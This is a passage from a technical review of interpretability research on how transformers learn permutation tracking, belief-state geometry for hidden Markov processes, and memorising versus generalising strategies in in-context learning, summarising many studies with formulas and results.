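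Both types of model were accurate up to roughly the length of their training sequences and then deteriorated quickly, but they failed in different ways. Associative models started getting the parity and the full arrangement wrong at the same length, whereas parity-associative models still got the parity right at lengths where they got the arrangement wrong. Associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences and learned faster. In a separate experiment that increased the length in stages, only models on course to learn the associative algorithm could go from 25 permutations to 50 without further training.

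The order of the training examples alone can determine which mechanism a model learns. But the odds of learning each mechanism depend strongly on the architecture and starting weights, and hardly at all on model size. Li and colleagues compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the mechanisms. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had already been trained on ordinary text, and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights.

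The team could also steer models toward either algorithm. Training a model to predict only the parity before giving it the full task led it to learn the parity-associative algorithm, even when it was a pretrained Pythia model that would normally have learned the associative algorithm. Models first trained to predict artificial documents in which some permutations tended to occur together always learned the associative algorithm. Training on documents made of random permutations had no such effect.

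One of the team's predictions about training failed. They expected that starting with short sequences would favour the associative algorithm, because parity should be less useful on those sequences. Of five GPT-2 models trained this way, two learned the associative algorithm and three learned the parity-associative one.

A model's early errors show which algorithm it is learning. A model learning the parity-associative algorithm first gets the parity right across the whole sequence and only later the arrangement, while one learning the associative algorithm improves on both together.

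### Predicting the order of learning

Parity also comes first in networks that combine only two permutations. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, the sign representation appeared after about 250 passes through the training data and the standard representation after about 50,000. Marchetti and colleagues derived a formula for this order. They analysed a network with one hidden layer that receives k group elements and must give their product. Its units compute a polynomial of degree k, and its starting weights are extremely small. Among the irreducible representations that the network has not yet learned, the next one should be the one with the highest value of

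s^(k+1) / (C · n)^((k−1)/2).

Here n is the number of rows in the irreducible representation's matrices, C is 1 if those matrices can be written with real numbers and 2 otherwise, and s measures how strongly the representation features in the vectors that encode the group elements.

If each element is just an arbitrary symbol, s is the same for every irreducible representation that matters, so those with smaller matrices come first. The team tested this on D3, the group of rotations and reflections of a triangle, which is equivalent to the group of six permutations of three objects. With s equal to 1, the sign scores 1 at every length, while the two-dimensional representation scores 0.71 for k = 2, 0.50 for k = 3, 0.35 for k = 4 and 0.25 for k = 5. The formula predicts that the sign will always come first and that its advantage will grow with the length of the sequence. In training, the sign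 did come first, and the delay before the two-dimensional representation appeared grew with each increase in length.

This did test a derived prediction, but other settings varied along with sequence length. The team used larger starting weights for longer sequences and a lower learning rate for k = 2 than for the other lengths. Both settings can affect the delay.

The formula may also explain why Chughtai and colleagues could not find a strict order among the larger irreducible representations. For pairs of permutations of five objects, the sign again scores 1, but matrices with four, five and six rows score 0.50, 0.45 and 0.41. Differences this small could easily disappear in Chughtai and colleagues' networks, which did not meet the formula's assumptions because they had ReLU units and trained on only some of the pairs.

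A different encoding can reverse the order. For k = 2, the two-dimensional representation of D3 comes before the sign if it is about 12% stronger in the encoding. For k = 5, it would have to be about 26% stronger. The order therefore depends on the encoding, the length and the type of network as well as the group. In their other experiments, Marchetti and colleagues chose encodings with well-separated strengths so that the network would learn in distinct steps, which made the predicted order easier to see.

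This formula predicts which irreducible representation appears first, so it is compatible with He and colleagues' finding that representations with larger matrices end up with more hidden units. Both patterns occurred in the network that Chughtai and colleagues examined. The sign representation appeared first but ended up with only seven of the 128 hidden units, while the standard representation had 119.

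The number of layers matters for sequences here too. A network with one hidden layer has to combine all k elements at once, and the width it needs grows exponentially with k. For addition modulo 11, the construction by Marchetti and colleagues uses 30 hidden units for two numbers and 1,120 for six. A recurrent network can keep a fixed width by combining the elements one at a time, and a deeper network can combine them in pairs over about log₂ k layers. All three can use the same irreducible representations, but they combine the elements differently.

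Marchetti and colleagues prove that these recurrent and deeper solutions exist, but not that training will find them. However, they found that recurrent networks trained on one family of groups learned irreducible representations one at a time and largely kept them separate from step to step, as in the construction. For transformers, the best evidence that training finds the pairwise method comes from the associative models that Li and colleagues examined.

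## Hidden Markov processes: a representation predicted in advance

Most of the theory about modular addition and permutations came after someone had examined a trained network, but for hidden Markov processes the theory came first and predicted an unusual shape, which researchers then looked for. A hidden Markov process moves between states that an observer cannot see and emits a symbol at each step. The symbols are only uncertain evidence about the current state, so the best summary of everything seen so far is a probability distribution over the states, called the belief state.

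### Updating a belief

Each symbol has a matrix. The number in row i and column j is the probability that the process, when in state i, emits that symbol and moves to state j. For example, a process with two states and two symbols might have these matrices:

matrix for A = [[0.4, 0.1], [0.1, 0.1]]
matrix for B = [[0.1, 0.4], [0.4, 0.4]]

When a symbol appears, an ideal observer multiplies the current belief by that symbol's matrix T and then normalises the result, which means dividing by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1:

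new belief = (belief × T) / (sum of the entries of belief × T)

Bayes' rule updates the belief one symbol at a time. Suppose the belief is (0.5, 0.5) and the next symbol is A. The first entry of the product is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25, and the second is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1. Their sum, 0.35, is the probability of seeing an A. Dividing both entries by this sum gives the new belief, (0.71, 0.29), so the A has made the first state more likely.

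### Why the beliefs can form a fractal

With two states, a belief is a point on a line, because one probability determines the other. If the observer starts from (0.5, 0.5), the probability of the first state is always between 0.65 and 0.77 after an A and between 0.29 and 0.44 after a B, so no sequence of symbols leads to a value between 0.44 and 0.65.

Each range splits again according to the second-to-last symbol. The sequence AA gives 0.76 and BA gives 0.68, and another gap separates the values for sequences ending in AA from those for sequences ending in BA. Every earlier symbol adds a further split, so the points form a fractal, in which each cluster contains smaller clusters with gaps between them. With three states, a belief is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state, and the fractals can be much more intricate.

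Predicting several steps ahead takes more information than predicting the next symbol. Consider a process that produces 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Suppose an observer who does not know where the cycle began sees a 0 followed by a 1. The next digit must be the random one, so it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the observer instead sees a 1 followed by a 0, either of them could have been the random digit, and the next digit is also equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 if the observer saw 0 then 1, and has a 25% chance of being 0 if the observer saw 1 then 0.

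In computational mechanics, a field of physics that studies what optimal prediction requires, an ideal observer must distinguish two histories whenever they imply different probabilities for any part of the future.

### Finding the fractal in a transformer

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) predicted that a transformer trained only to predict the next token would represent these belief states. A recurrent network provably needs the information in them to predict optimally, because it cannot recover anything its state has lost. That proof doesn't apply to a transformer, which can access all earlier tokens at every position, so the prediction was a hypothesis.

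Their main test used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. In their version, the process stays in the same state 90% of the time, and each state has its own token, which appears 85% of the time. They trained a transformer with four layers on sequences of ten tokens. For every possible input, they calculated the ideal belief b and recorded the network's residual stream a. This is the running list of numbers, 64 in this network, to which each layer adds its results. They then used ordinary linear regression to find the matrix W and the constants c that best fitted

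b ≈ Wa + c.

Researchers call such a fitted formula a probe. When Shai and colleagues plotted the probe's output for all the inputs, the points closely matched the fractal they had calculated from the process.

They also checked whether the fit was an artefact. The fractal emerged gradually during training, so the architecture alone did not produce it. A probe fitted to 20% of the data worked about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs, so that each input had the wrong one, the fitted points all collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

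Mess3 cannot show whether a network represents anything beyond the next token, because its next-token probabilities determine the belief. Shai and colleagues therefore also used a process that produces two random bits followed by their XOR. It has 36 belief states, many of which imply the same next-token probabilities. The distances between the network's representations of these states matched the distances between the beliefs well (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and the differences in next-token probabilities much less well (R² = 0.31). The whole geometry appeared only when the team combined the activity of all the layers.

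The task does not require a network to represent the beliefs linearly either. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand, which solves the XOR task perfectly without doing so. An analyst could derive from the task which beliefs to distinguish and how far apart they lie, but not that a linear probe could recover them, which depends on what training tends to produce.

### What a linear fit can show

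A probe can recover information that a network contains but does not use. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested for this in Shai's Mess3 network. They fitted a probe in the same way, used it to shift the network's activity towards a different belief, and checked whether the output changed accordingly. The probe decoded the beliefs almost perfectly, but the shifts had virtually no effect on the output.

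The cause lies in how ordinary regression assigns weights. If one describes the activity along independent directions, the probe's weight for a direction is

weight = covariance with the belief / (variance of the activity + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples and λ is zero in ordinary regression. A direction along which the activity hardly varies can therefore get an enormous weight from a very faint correlation. In this network, a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5% of the probe's squared weight.

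Ridge regression uses a positive λ, which limits such weights. Emneby and colleagues fitted ridge probes with different values of λ and chose the one whose shifts worked best. With this probe, the output mostly changed as the new belief implied, and the error after the shifts fell from 0.214 to 0.002. But the probe's error in decoding the beliefs was about 42 times larger than the ordinary probe's, and the fractal it recovered was visibly distorted. The network uses a representation of the beliefs, but a less exact one than the original picture suggests. The shifts came just before the output, so they tested how the network turns a belief into a prediction, not how it updates a belief.

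Good decoding may not require training. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained small transformers on processes with four hidden states and six symbols. Ridge probes recovered the ideal beliefs about as well from untrained networks as from trained ones, and the last four tokens alone were as good or better. Random weights can preserve much information about recent tokens, which largely determine the belief in these processes. The gradual appearance of the fractal in Shai's network is better evidence of learning, because it is a change in the same network during training.

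X also grouped the trained networks' activity into four clusters, one for each hidden state, and copied activity from one sequence into another. When the symbols were clear evidence of the state, copying activity from a different cluster changed the output about 27 times as much as copying it from the same cluster. When the symbols were poor evidence, both kinds of copying barely changed the output, and the clusters did not follow the process's transitions, although the networks still predicted almost as well as an ideal observer.

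### How attention approximates the update

The ideal update computes each belief recursively from the one before, so it poses the same problem for a transformer as tracking permutations step by step. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) investigated how a one-layer transformer handles this. They looked at the directions in which the activity varied most, which can be found without fitting a probe to the beliefs. They found the expected fractal at the end of the layer and a different fractal halfway through, after attention but before the ordinary hidden units.

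Their explanation is that attention treats each token as a separate piece of evidence and adds up the effects:

constrained belief = π + Σ (b_s − π)

Here π is the belief before any tokens, and b_s is the belief about the current state if the token at position s were the only one seen. Mess3 moves to each of the other two states with probability x, so a token's effect is multiplied by 1 − 3x at every step. When x is 0.15, this factor is 0.55, so a token three places back has about 17% of its original effect.

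Adding the effects exaggerates repeated evidence. Suppose x is 0.15 and each state's own token appears 60% of the time. After the same token appears ten times in a row, the sum gives that token's state a probability of 92%, while the ideal update gives 82%. The hidden units then correct the error by stretching and compressing the intermediate fractal into the final one. Piotrowski and colleagues do not have a full mathematical description of this last step.

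They worked out the constrained update after seeing how the attention patterns decayed, so they did not predict the intermediate fractal from the task. But they could check other consequences of the equation. It correctly implied that the information attention copies from a given token always points in the same direction, and it gave the relative sizes of the attention weights. It also implied that some versions of Mess3 need a second attention head. If x is greater than 1/3, the factor 1 − 3x is negative, so a token's effect should alternate between positive and negative, but attention weights cannot be negative. Networks with one head did represent the beliefs poorly in these cases. In networks with two heads, one supplied the positive effects and the other the negative ones.

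The constrained equation fitted closely when each state's own token appeared between 20% and 60% of the time, but less well outside that range. The embeddings at the first two positions pointed in the opposite direction from the predicted one, and Piotrowski and colleagues do not know why. Even so, the final representation followed from the task, but how the network computed it depended on the architecture, because attention adds up evidence in parallel.

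### Several processes at once

A network can represent its beliefs about several hidden processes in two ways. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026), each token combined the outputs of five independent processes, but the data didn't mark the separate parts. Each process has three hidden states, so the belief about it varies in two dimensions. A network could represent every combination of states jointly, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or use a factored representation, which tracks each process separately and takes 5 × 2 = 10. When the processes are independent, both representations allow perfect prediction.

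The trained transformers used the factored layout. Eleven dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in their activity, whereas the joint layout would need 135. The parts devoted to different processes were nearly at right angles to each other, so a change in one hardly affected the others. Networks with enough room for the joint layout also used the factored one.

This could mean only that training finds the more compact of two perfect solutions. To test for a stronger preference, Shai and colleagues replaced some tokens with random ones. The inputs don't mark which tokens are random, so evidence about one process now affects how much weight to give evidence about the others. Tracking the processes separately loses this information. At every noise level, the activity still shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With a lot of noise, it later spread into more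 dimensions and the predictions improved. An analyst who considered only the best possible predictor would have been wrong about the early stage of training.

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, extended the analysis to processes that influence each other. Their "agents" are simple random machines, each taking the other's output as its input. The team proved that an observer who sees everything the agents emit can keep a separate belief about each one without losing any information, provided the initial beliefs are independent. Linear probes recovered both beliefs from a trained transformer, with an R² of at least 0.992.

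They also tested the representation by replacing the belief about one agent with a belief from another sequence. This moved the network's predictions about 98% of the way to those the new belief implied, though replacement worked less well for some other processes they tried. The number of dimensions grew in proportion to the number of agents, as the factored layout requires.

Removing one agent's actions from the sequence entangled the beliefs about the two agents and raised the ideal number of dimensions from 8 to about 22. In the trained networks, the number of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variation rose from 16 to 27 on average. The task analysis therefore predicted the direction of the change but not the exact numbers.

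An analyst also needs to know which parts to look for. Ehrlich and colleagues proved that any process with two streams of symbols can be described as two agents influencing each other. The same data may allow several such descriptions, but the researchers leave open which one a transformer would learn.

### Belief states in large language models

All of these networks had trained on the process in question. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead gave hidden Markov sequences to six existing language models with up to about nine billion parameters. Each prompt contained 20,000 letters from one process. With no further training, the models had to work out the pattern from the prompt.

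The team chose 40 processes that the models could predict well. Linear probes recovered the ideal beliefs in every model, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 across models and processes. For two of the four families of processes, the activity contained more information about the beliefs than a linear fit could get from the true next-token probabilities. The result varied for a third family, and for the fourth, Mess3, the beliefs and the next-token probabilities contain equivalent information.

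Part of this success probably has a simpler explanation, because probes also did surprisingly well when the prompts contained sequences with only short-range patterns. The main model, Qwen3.5-9B, typically predicted about as accurately as a method that considers only the last three to five letters, so its output did not reflect everything the probes could find.

Balcells and colleagues therefore also intervened on the network's activity. They fitted the regression in the opposite direction, from beliefs to activity, which avoids the inflated weights that Emneby and colleagues described. They then replaced the beliefs at the last ten positions with beliefs from another sequence. When they did this in the final third of the layers, the output moved towards the predictions that the new beliefs implied. Inserting random beliefs did not have this effect.

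This is good evidence that the models use something in the belief representation. But a belief also determines the next-token probabilities, so the models may have used only the information about those probabilities. The team then changed the beliefs while keeping the next-token probabilities fixed. The change carried through to later layers, but it is still unknown whether it affects predictions further ahead.

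Nobody knows the true hidden states of ordinary text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) gets around this by adding a known one. A language model wrote ordinary text while researchers steered it along internal directions that followed a Markov chain of their choosing. Transformers trained on this text learned the belief geometry. The planted variable should have formed a ring, but the ring was not visible in the directions in which the activity varied most.

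*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched the language model Gemma-2-9B for triangles and similar shapes without knowing what they might represent, and found 13 candidates. In five of them, position within the shape predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than any single feature did. Only one of those five also scored highly when Levinson steered the model from one corner towards another. Its corners seemed to correspond to third-person, first-person and second-person text, although the second-person corner was hard to identify even in unaltered examples.

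Flat triangles may also be a poor description of beliefs in language models. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports curved surfaces in Llama 3.2 when the model infers the distribution behind a series of numbers. Researchers cannot calculate the ideal beliefs for natural language in advance, so they are still searching for shapes and interpreting them afterwards.

### Sequences missing from training

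An ideal observer's beliefs depend on the process, but a network learns only from the examples it sees. In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) studied what happens when some of the examples are missing. Their data were groups of three tokens in random order. One token, the parent, represented a common cause with two possible values. The other two, the children, each matched the parent's value with probability p. Each of the three contexts had its own tokens and its own value of p (0.7, 0.8 or 0.9).

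When the parent comes last, the network has to infer it from the two children. An ideal observer adds the evidence in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds for one value against the other. Each child contributes λ = log(p/(1 − p)) in favour of its own value, so two children that agree give 2λ and two that disagree give 0. If p is 0.8, one child makes the odds 4 to 1, and two that agree make them 16 to 1.

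In one context, Mohammadpour and Franke removed every training signal for this inference, so the network never learned which parent follows two children. They point out that the ideal-learner analysis lists the beliefs to track but does not predict what a network will do in cases it has never seen. They expected networks to generalise because, if tokens with the same role had similar embeddings in all three contexts, a mechanism learned in two could also work in the third.

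The experiment used 45 tiny transformers, with 15 seeds for each choice of context. The networks generalised, though their error on the missing cases was about ten times their overall error. The embeddings had the expected structure, with one direction separating parents from children and another separating the two values.

An ideal observer who has seen only children needs five values for the log-odds: −2λ, −λ, 0, λ and 2λ. After attention, the relevant coordinate in the networks had only three, for evidence in one direction, evidence in the other and no net evidence. Attention averages the tokens, so two children that agree produce the same value as one.

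The missing factor of two came mostly from layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales the activity before the output. The average of two different tokens is smaller than a single token in the directions that identify their roles, and rescaling compensates for this, which amplifies the evidence. In the context with missing examples, the activity shrank only 67% as much as in the others, and the networks were underconfident after two children that agreed.

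Mohammadpour and Franke then shifted the three-valued coordinate directly. After one child, the predictions for the parent and the other child changed together, closely following Bayes' rule. After two children, the same shift changed the prediction for the parent more, by about the amount the rescaling implies. The networks therefore used the belief much as an ideal observer would, but they stored the direction of the evidence in one place and its amount in another, a split that the task gives no reason to expect.

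## In-context learning: memorised tasks or a general rule

Mohammadpour and Franke's networks could handle cases missing from their training because those cases resembled ones they had seen. In-context learning raises the same issue for whole tasks. It lets a trained network perform a task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. For example, a language model can read three English words with their French translations and then translate a fourth. The network could be identifying which of its training tasks the examples belong to, or applying a general rule that also works for tasks it never trained on.

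### Two ideal strategies

Much of the research uses linear regression, which means predicting a number y from a weighted sum of inputs. Each task has its own hidden weights w, and

y = w · x + noise.

The network receives several pairs of x and y from one task, followed by a new x, and has to predict the matching y. Before training, the researchers draw a fixed number of tasks at random from a much larger family, in which the tasks' weights follow a bell curve centred on zero. The network trains only on the tasks they drew.

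The memorising predictor is the ideal strategy for those training tasks. It estimates w as a Bayesian average of their weights, w₁ to w_D:

ŵ = p₁w₁ + … + p_D w_D, with p_t proportional to exp(−Σ(y_i − w_t · x_i)² / 2σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, the sum runs over the examples in the input, and the shares p_t add up to 1. A task that fits the examples closely gets a large share.

The generalising predictor is the ideal strategy for the whole family. In this case it is ridge regression:

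ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

X contains the example inputs, y contains their outputs, and I is the identity matrix. If each input is a single number, the formula reduces to Σxy / (Σx² + σ²). This is the slope of the best-fitting line through the origin, shrunk slightly towards zero.

Suppose training included only two tasks, with slopes 1 and −1, and σ² is 0.25. The input contains the examples (1, 0.5) and (2, 1), which lie on a line with slope 0.5. The squared errors add up to 1.25 for a slope of 1 and 11.25 for a slope of −1, so the memorising predictor gives almost all the weight to the slope-1 task. It predicts 4 for a new x of 4. Ridge regression estimates the slope as 2.5/5.25, or 0.48, and predicts 1.9, much closer to the correct answer of 2. If the examples are instead (1, 1) and (2, 2), which fit the slope-1 task exactly, the memorising predictor gives the correct answer of 4 and ridge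 regression gives 3.8.

The memorising predictor has the lowest possible average error on the training tasks, so anyone who expected training to find the best solution to its objective would always predict that the network will memorise.

### The number of training tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) showed in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* that this prediction often fails. They trained transformers on varying numbers of tasks, each with eight weights and up to 16 examples. Networks trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks increased further, the networks moved towards ridge regression and eventually solved new tasks almost as well as possible.

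The team then gave the networks more training examples without adding any tasks. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, this encouraged memorising, as one would expect. Above it, further training brought the networks closer to ridge regression. The networks also did better on new tasks than a blurred version of the memorising predictor, so they were not simply storing the training tasks imprecisely.

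The threshold depended on the network and its training as well as the task. Stronger weight decay lowered it, and in a small transformer, extra layers or longer embeddings raised it. An analyst could have written down both predictors in advance, but would have needed to know these details to choose between them.

Training time also affects which strategy a network uses. Singh and colleagues reported in 2023 that a network can learn a general strategy for a classification task and later lose it. Researchers call this transience, and it is the reverse of grokking. Here the memorising predictor has the lower training loss, so training always favours switching to it to some extent.

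### A trade-off between fit and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tried to explain both effects with a single formula. Their approach is a rational analysis in Anderson's sense, with a transformer in place of a human mind. They studied three kinds of task:

| Setting | Input | Memorising predictor | Generalising predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
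| Balls and urns | Coloured balls drawn from one urn | Averages the training urns, weighted by how well they fit the draws | Counts each colour so far and adds one |
| Linear regression | Pairs of x and y, then a new x | Averages the training tasks | Ridge regression |
| Classification | Noisy items with labels, then an unlabelled item | Compares the last item with items stored in training | Compares it with the items in the input and copies a label |

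The formula treats a network's output as a mixture of the two predictors' outputs, M and G:

output = s × M + (1 − s) × G, where s = 1/(1 + e^(−η))

The quantity η is the log-odds in favour of memorising. If η is 0, the two predictors count equally, and if it is 3, the memorising predictor has 95% of the weight. After N training steps on D tasks,

η = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL(D) − ln 2 · (C_M^β − C_G^β).

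The first term measures fit to the data. ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage in average loss on the training tasks, and it counts for more as training continues. The exponent 1 − α allows for diminishing returns, so if α is 0.5, four times as much training only doubles the term. The second term penalises complexity, where C_M and C_G are the complexities of the two predictors. The constants α, β and γ must be fitted to the behaviour of trained networks.

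Early in training the penalty is the larger term, so the network uses the simpler general strategy. The first term grows until it exceeds the penalty, and the network shifts to memorising. Adding tasks delays this shift because the memorising predictor has to store them all, which makes it more complex, and because its advantage in loss shrinks. On this account, Raventós's threshold is the number of tasks above which the shift would take longer than anyone trains the network.

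Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on 72 combinations of setting, input length, task size and network width. For each combination, they trained 11 networks on 4 to 4,096 tasks and fitted the three constants to 80% of the measurements. The formula predicted the networks' outputs closely, including on the held-out measurements. On average, it accounted for 97% of the variation in outputs for linear regression. The rank correlation for balls and urns was 0.97, and the agreement for classification was 0.92. The predicted weight on memorising also correlated at 0.98 or more with a direct measure of which predictor each network resembled.

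This is an impressive result for a formula with three constants, although the held-out measurements came from the same grid of training times and numbers of tasks as the rest. The formula also does not apply to the start of training, when a network resembles neither predictor. The team used a cutoff to decide when that phase ended.

### New predictions

The formula implies that a network's progress towards memorising should follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against N^(1−α) instead of N. The curves fitted closely, but each training run had three further constants of its own. The second prediction was that behaviour would change rapidly near the crossover. This was a weak test, because Wurgaft and colleagues calculated the rate of change from the fitted S-curves, whose shape already implies a rapid change in the middle.

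A more demanding prediction concerns when the general strategy gives way. Setting η to zero gives the crossover time:

N* = [penalty / (γ · ΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

This time should grow faster than the number of tasks. To check, the team trained networks on up to 128 urns for 100,000 steps, on 256 urns for 2 million and on 512 urns for 10 million. The crossover time did grow faster than the number of urns, although the last two crossovers came later than the formula predicted. The experiment also depended on gradually lowering the learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment). With a constant rate, some networks stopped before they had fully memorised the tasks, which the formula does not account for.

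If the formula is right, Raventós and colleagues were wrong to conclude that more training always favours ridge regression above the threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues argue that the earlier study reached this conclusion because it looked only at the distance to ridge regression. In their own networks, outputs moved closer to ridge regression but approached the memorising predictor faster. However, the networks they single out were trained on 256 or 512 tasks. Raventós's thresholds were in the thousands even for a small transformer, so the disagreement may partly reflect differences between the experiments.

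The two teams also disagree about whether the networks are Bayesian. Raventós and colleagues called ridge regression non-Bayesian because it is not the best strategy for the tasks in the training data. Wurgaft and colleagues argue that it can be the rational choice for a learner that starts with a preference for simple strategies. The second view fits the results better, but only because it adds an assumption about the learner.

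### Measuring complexity

That assumption requires a measure of complexity, which the task does not provide. In theory, a predictor's complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes it, but nobody can calculate that length in general. Wurgaft and colleagues instead wrote each predictor as a Python program, compressed the program and its stored data with four standard tools, and used the smallest file size as its complexity.

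A program that is short in Python may be hard for a transformer to implement. This caused a visible failure in three of the classification conditions. With few tasks, the networks clearly memorised, even though memorising had hardly any advantage in loss. The likely reason is that a transformer can store a few items much more easily than it can copy a label from the input, but the two compressed programs were about the same size. The team multiplied the size of the general program by five in these conditions, which mostly restored the fit. This was a reasonable repair, but they could make it only after seeing what the networks did.

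The exponent β, which sets the strength of the penalty, also varied with the network. Networks with wider hidden layers memorised more, and their fitted β was lower. A description of the task is therefore not enough to work out how complex the two strategies are for a transformer or how much their complexity matters.

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) explains transience by a similar trade-off, but measures complexity inside the network. It uses the local learning coefficient, which estimates how many effective parameters the network uses. This measure suits transformers better than the size of a compressed Python file, but it requires a trained network, so it cannot help anyone predict a strategy from the task alone.

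Whether the general strategy comes first can depend on the task. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) describes transformers that first learned to classify handwritten characters from examples in the input and later came to rely on their weights. Transformers trained to fit sine waves relied on their weights first and on the examples later. A trade-off between fit and complexity could account for both orders, but predicting them would require knowing which strategy is simpler for the network.

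### Deriving the timing from the data

Two studies from late 2026 try to do without a separate measure of complexity. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, analysed the balls-and-urns task by counting the numbers a learner has to estimate. To describe D urns with k colours, it needs about D × k numbers. After n draws in total, an ideal learner's remaining error is approximately

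excess loss ≈ D · k / (2n).

The general strategy only has to turn the counts of k colours into k probabilities, which takes at most k² numbers, however many urns there are. With 32 colours and 512 urns, the general strategy takes at most 1,024 numbers and the memorising one takes 16,384. The network should therefore learn the general strategy first, and keep it for longer when there are more urns.

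Transformers matched both scales closely, without any fitted constants. When Cagnetta and Christensen plotted the loss against n/(Dk), the curves for different numbers of urns and colours coincided. This is closer to a true prediction from the task than Wurgaft's formula, but it concerns the amount of training data rather than the number of training steps. Cagnetta and Christensen also searched extensively for the best network size and settings in each case. Their argument assumes that the learner fits a linear map from counts to probabilities, and they acknowledge that they have not proved it applies to a trained transformer.

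They also object to the word "memorising", because the network stores the urns rather than the individual training sequences. It can still predict new draws from a familiar urn, which is a form of generalisation.

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, question whether there are two separate strategies at all. They studied kernel regression, a simpler learning method whose internal features stay fixed, and found that it acquires the memorising predictor piece by piece. First it learns the average of the training tasks. Next it learns a term that multiplies three quantities from the input:

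(Σ y_i x_i) · x_new

This term is already a rough version of ridge regression. Later terms depend on finer details of the training tasks and pull the predictions towards those tasks. On this view, the general rule is an unfinished version of the memorising predictor, and transience occurs when the network finishes learning that predictor.

The theory implies that the shape of the set of training tasks matters more than their number. A bell curve has no statistical structure beyond its mean and spread, so a set of tasks that closely resembles one leaves little to learn in the later terms. Turnbull and Simon tested this on transformers, using sets of 256 training tasks adjusted to have the same mean and spread but different kurtosis, which measures how common extreme values are compared with a bell curve. Networks trained on an ordinary random set soon began to memorise. Reducing the excess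 kurtosis to 30% of its original value delayed this, and removing it completely kept the networks using the general rule until the end of training.

This is a problem for Wurgaft's measure of complexity, because the two adjusted sets had the same number of tasks and would presumably compress to about the same size, yet the networks behaved differently. Turnbull and Simon also report that small differences in how well the memorising predictor performs on each set do not explain the delay.

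Turnbull and Simon's theory is incomplete for transformers. With eight weights and 16 examples, the three-part term supplies only about 64% of the generalising solution, but Raventós's transformers came very close to ridge regression. Turnbull and Simon suspect that transformers learn another useful term earlier than kernel regression does.

### What happens inside the networks

All these accounts predict a network's outputs, but different circuits can produce the same outputs. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, examined the circuits directly. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, which are random processes whose next state depends only on the current one. A network could identify which training chain had produced a sequence, or count how often each state had followed the current one.

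The general strategy used an induction head, a well-known circuit in which one layer marks each state with the state before it and the next layer looks up earlier occurrences of the current state. The memorising strategy used a different circuit, which turned each pair of neighbouring states into a list of numbers, averaged these lists over the whole sequence, and used the average to retrieve the stored chain. When the researchers replaced this average with the average from a sequence generated by another chain, the network's predictions switched to that chain. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that one strategy is an unfinished version of the other, although Turnbull and Simon studied a different task.

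Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds where Raventós and colleagues had found one. The first, at about 94 chains, depended on how quickly the induction head formed relative to the memorisation circuit. Slowing down the induction head roughly doubled this threshold, and speeding up memorisation raised it tenfold. Near the threshold, 64 networks that differed only in their seed split into two groups, one that formed an induction head early and one that still had none after 50,000 training steps. A formula based on training time and the number of tasks could not have predicted which group a network would join.

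They estimated the second threshold, which reflected the network's capacity, at about 7,000 chains. With fewer chains, the network eventually switched from the general strategy to memorising, but with more it could not store and retrieve enough of them, so the general strategy should last indefinitely. This is compatible with Cagnetta and Christensen, who call transience inevitable as the data grow but make an exception for networks with limited capacity.

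We can correctly predict that a network will generalise without knowing which circuit it will use. Gibson and colleagues built a reduced network that could not form an induction head, and it learned the general strategy with the averaging circuit instead. This required many more training chains and enough room to store the frequency of every possible pair of states.

The same ambiguity affects linear regression. A network could compute the ridge formula directly or approach its answer by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts an estimate to reduce the error. Several earlier studies concluded that transformers basically use gradient descent, and researchers have constructed weights that make a single attention layer perform one step of it. But *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) reports that a trained transformer with a simplified form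 of attention mainly learned the direct formula.

Which algorithm a network learns may also depend on its random seed. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) describes inputs designed to make one regression transformer give wrong answers. When the transformers had three or six layers, these inputs also caused errors in those trained from other seeds. This transfer weakened as the networks got larger, which suggests that different seeds may have produced different algorithms for the same regression task.

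## Arithmetic and planetary motion: accurate answers from piecemeal rules

Addition and planetary motion should be easy cases for a task analysis, because people have known compact solutions to both for centuries. The schoolbook method of adding in columns and carrying works for numbers of any length, and Newton's law of gravitation gives the force on any planet from two masses and a distance. But researchers have mostly found that networks with accurate answers have learned piecemeal rules instead of the equivalents of these solutions that a task analysis would naturally predict.

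### A bag of heuristics

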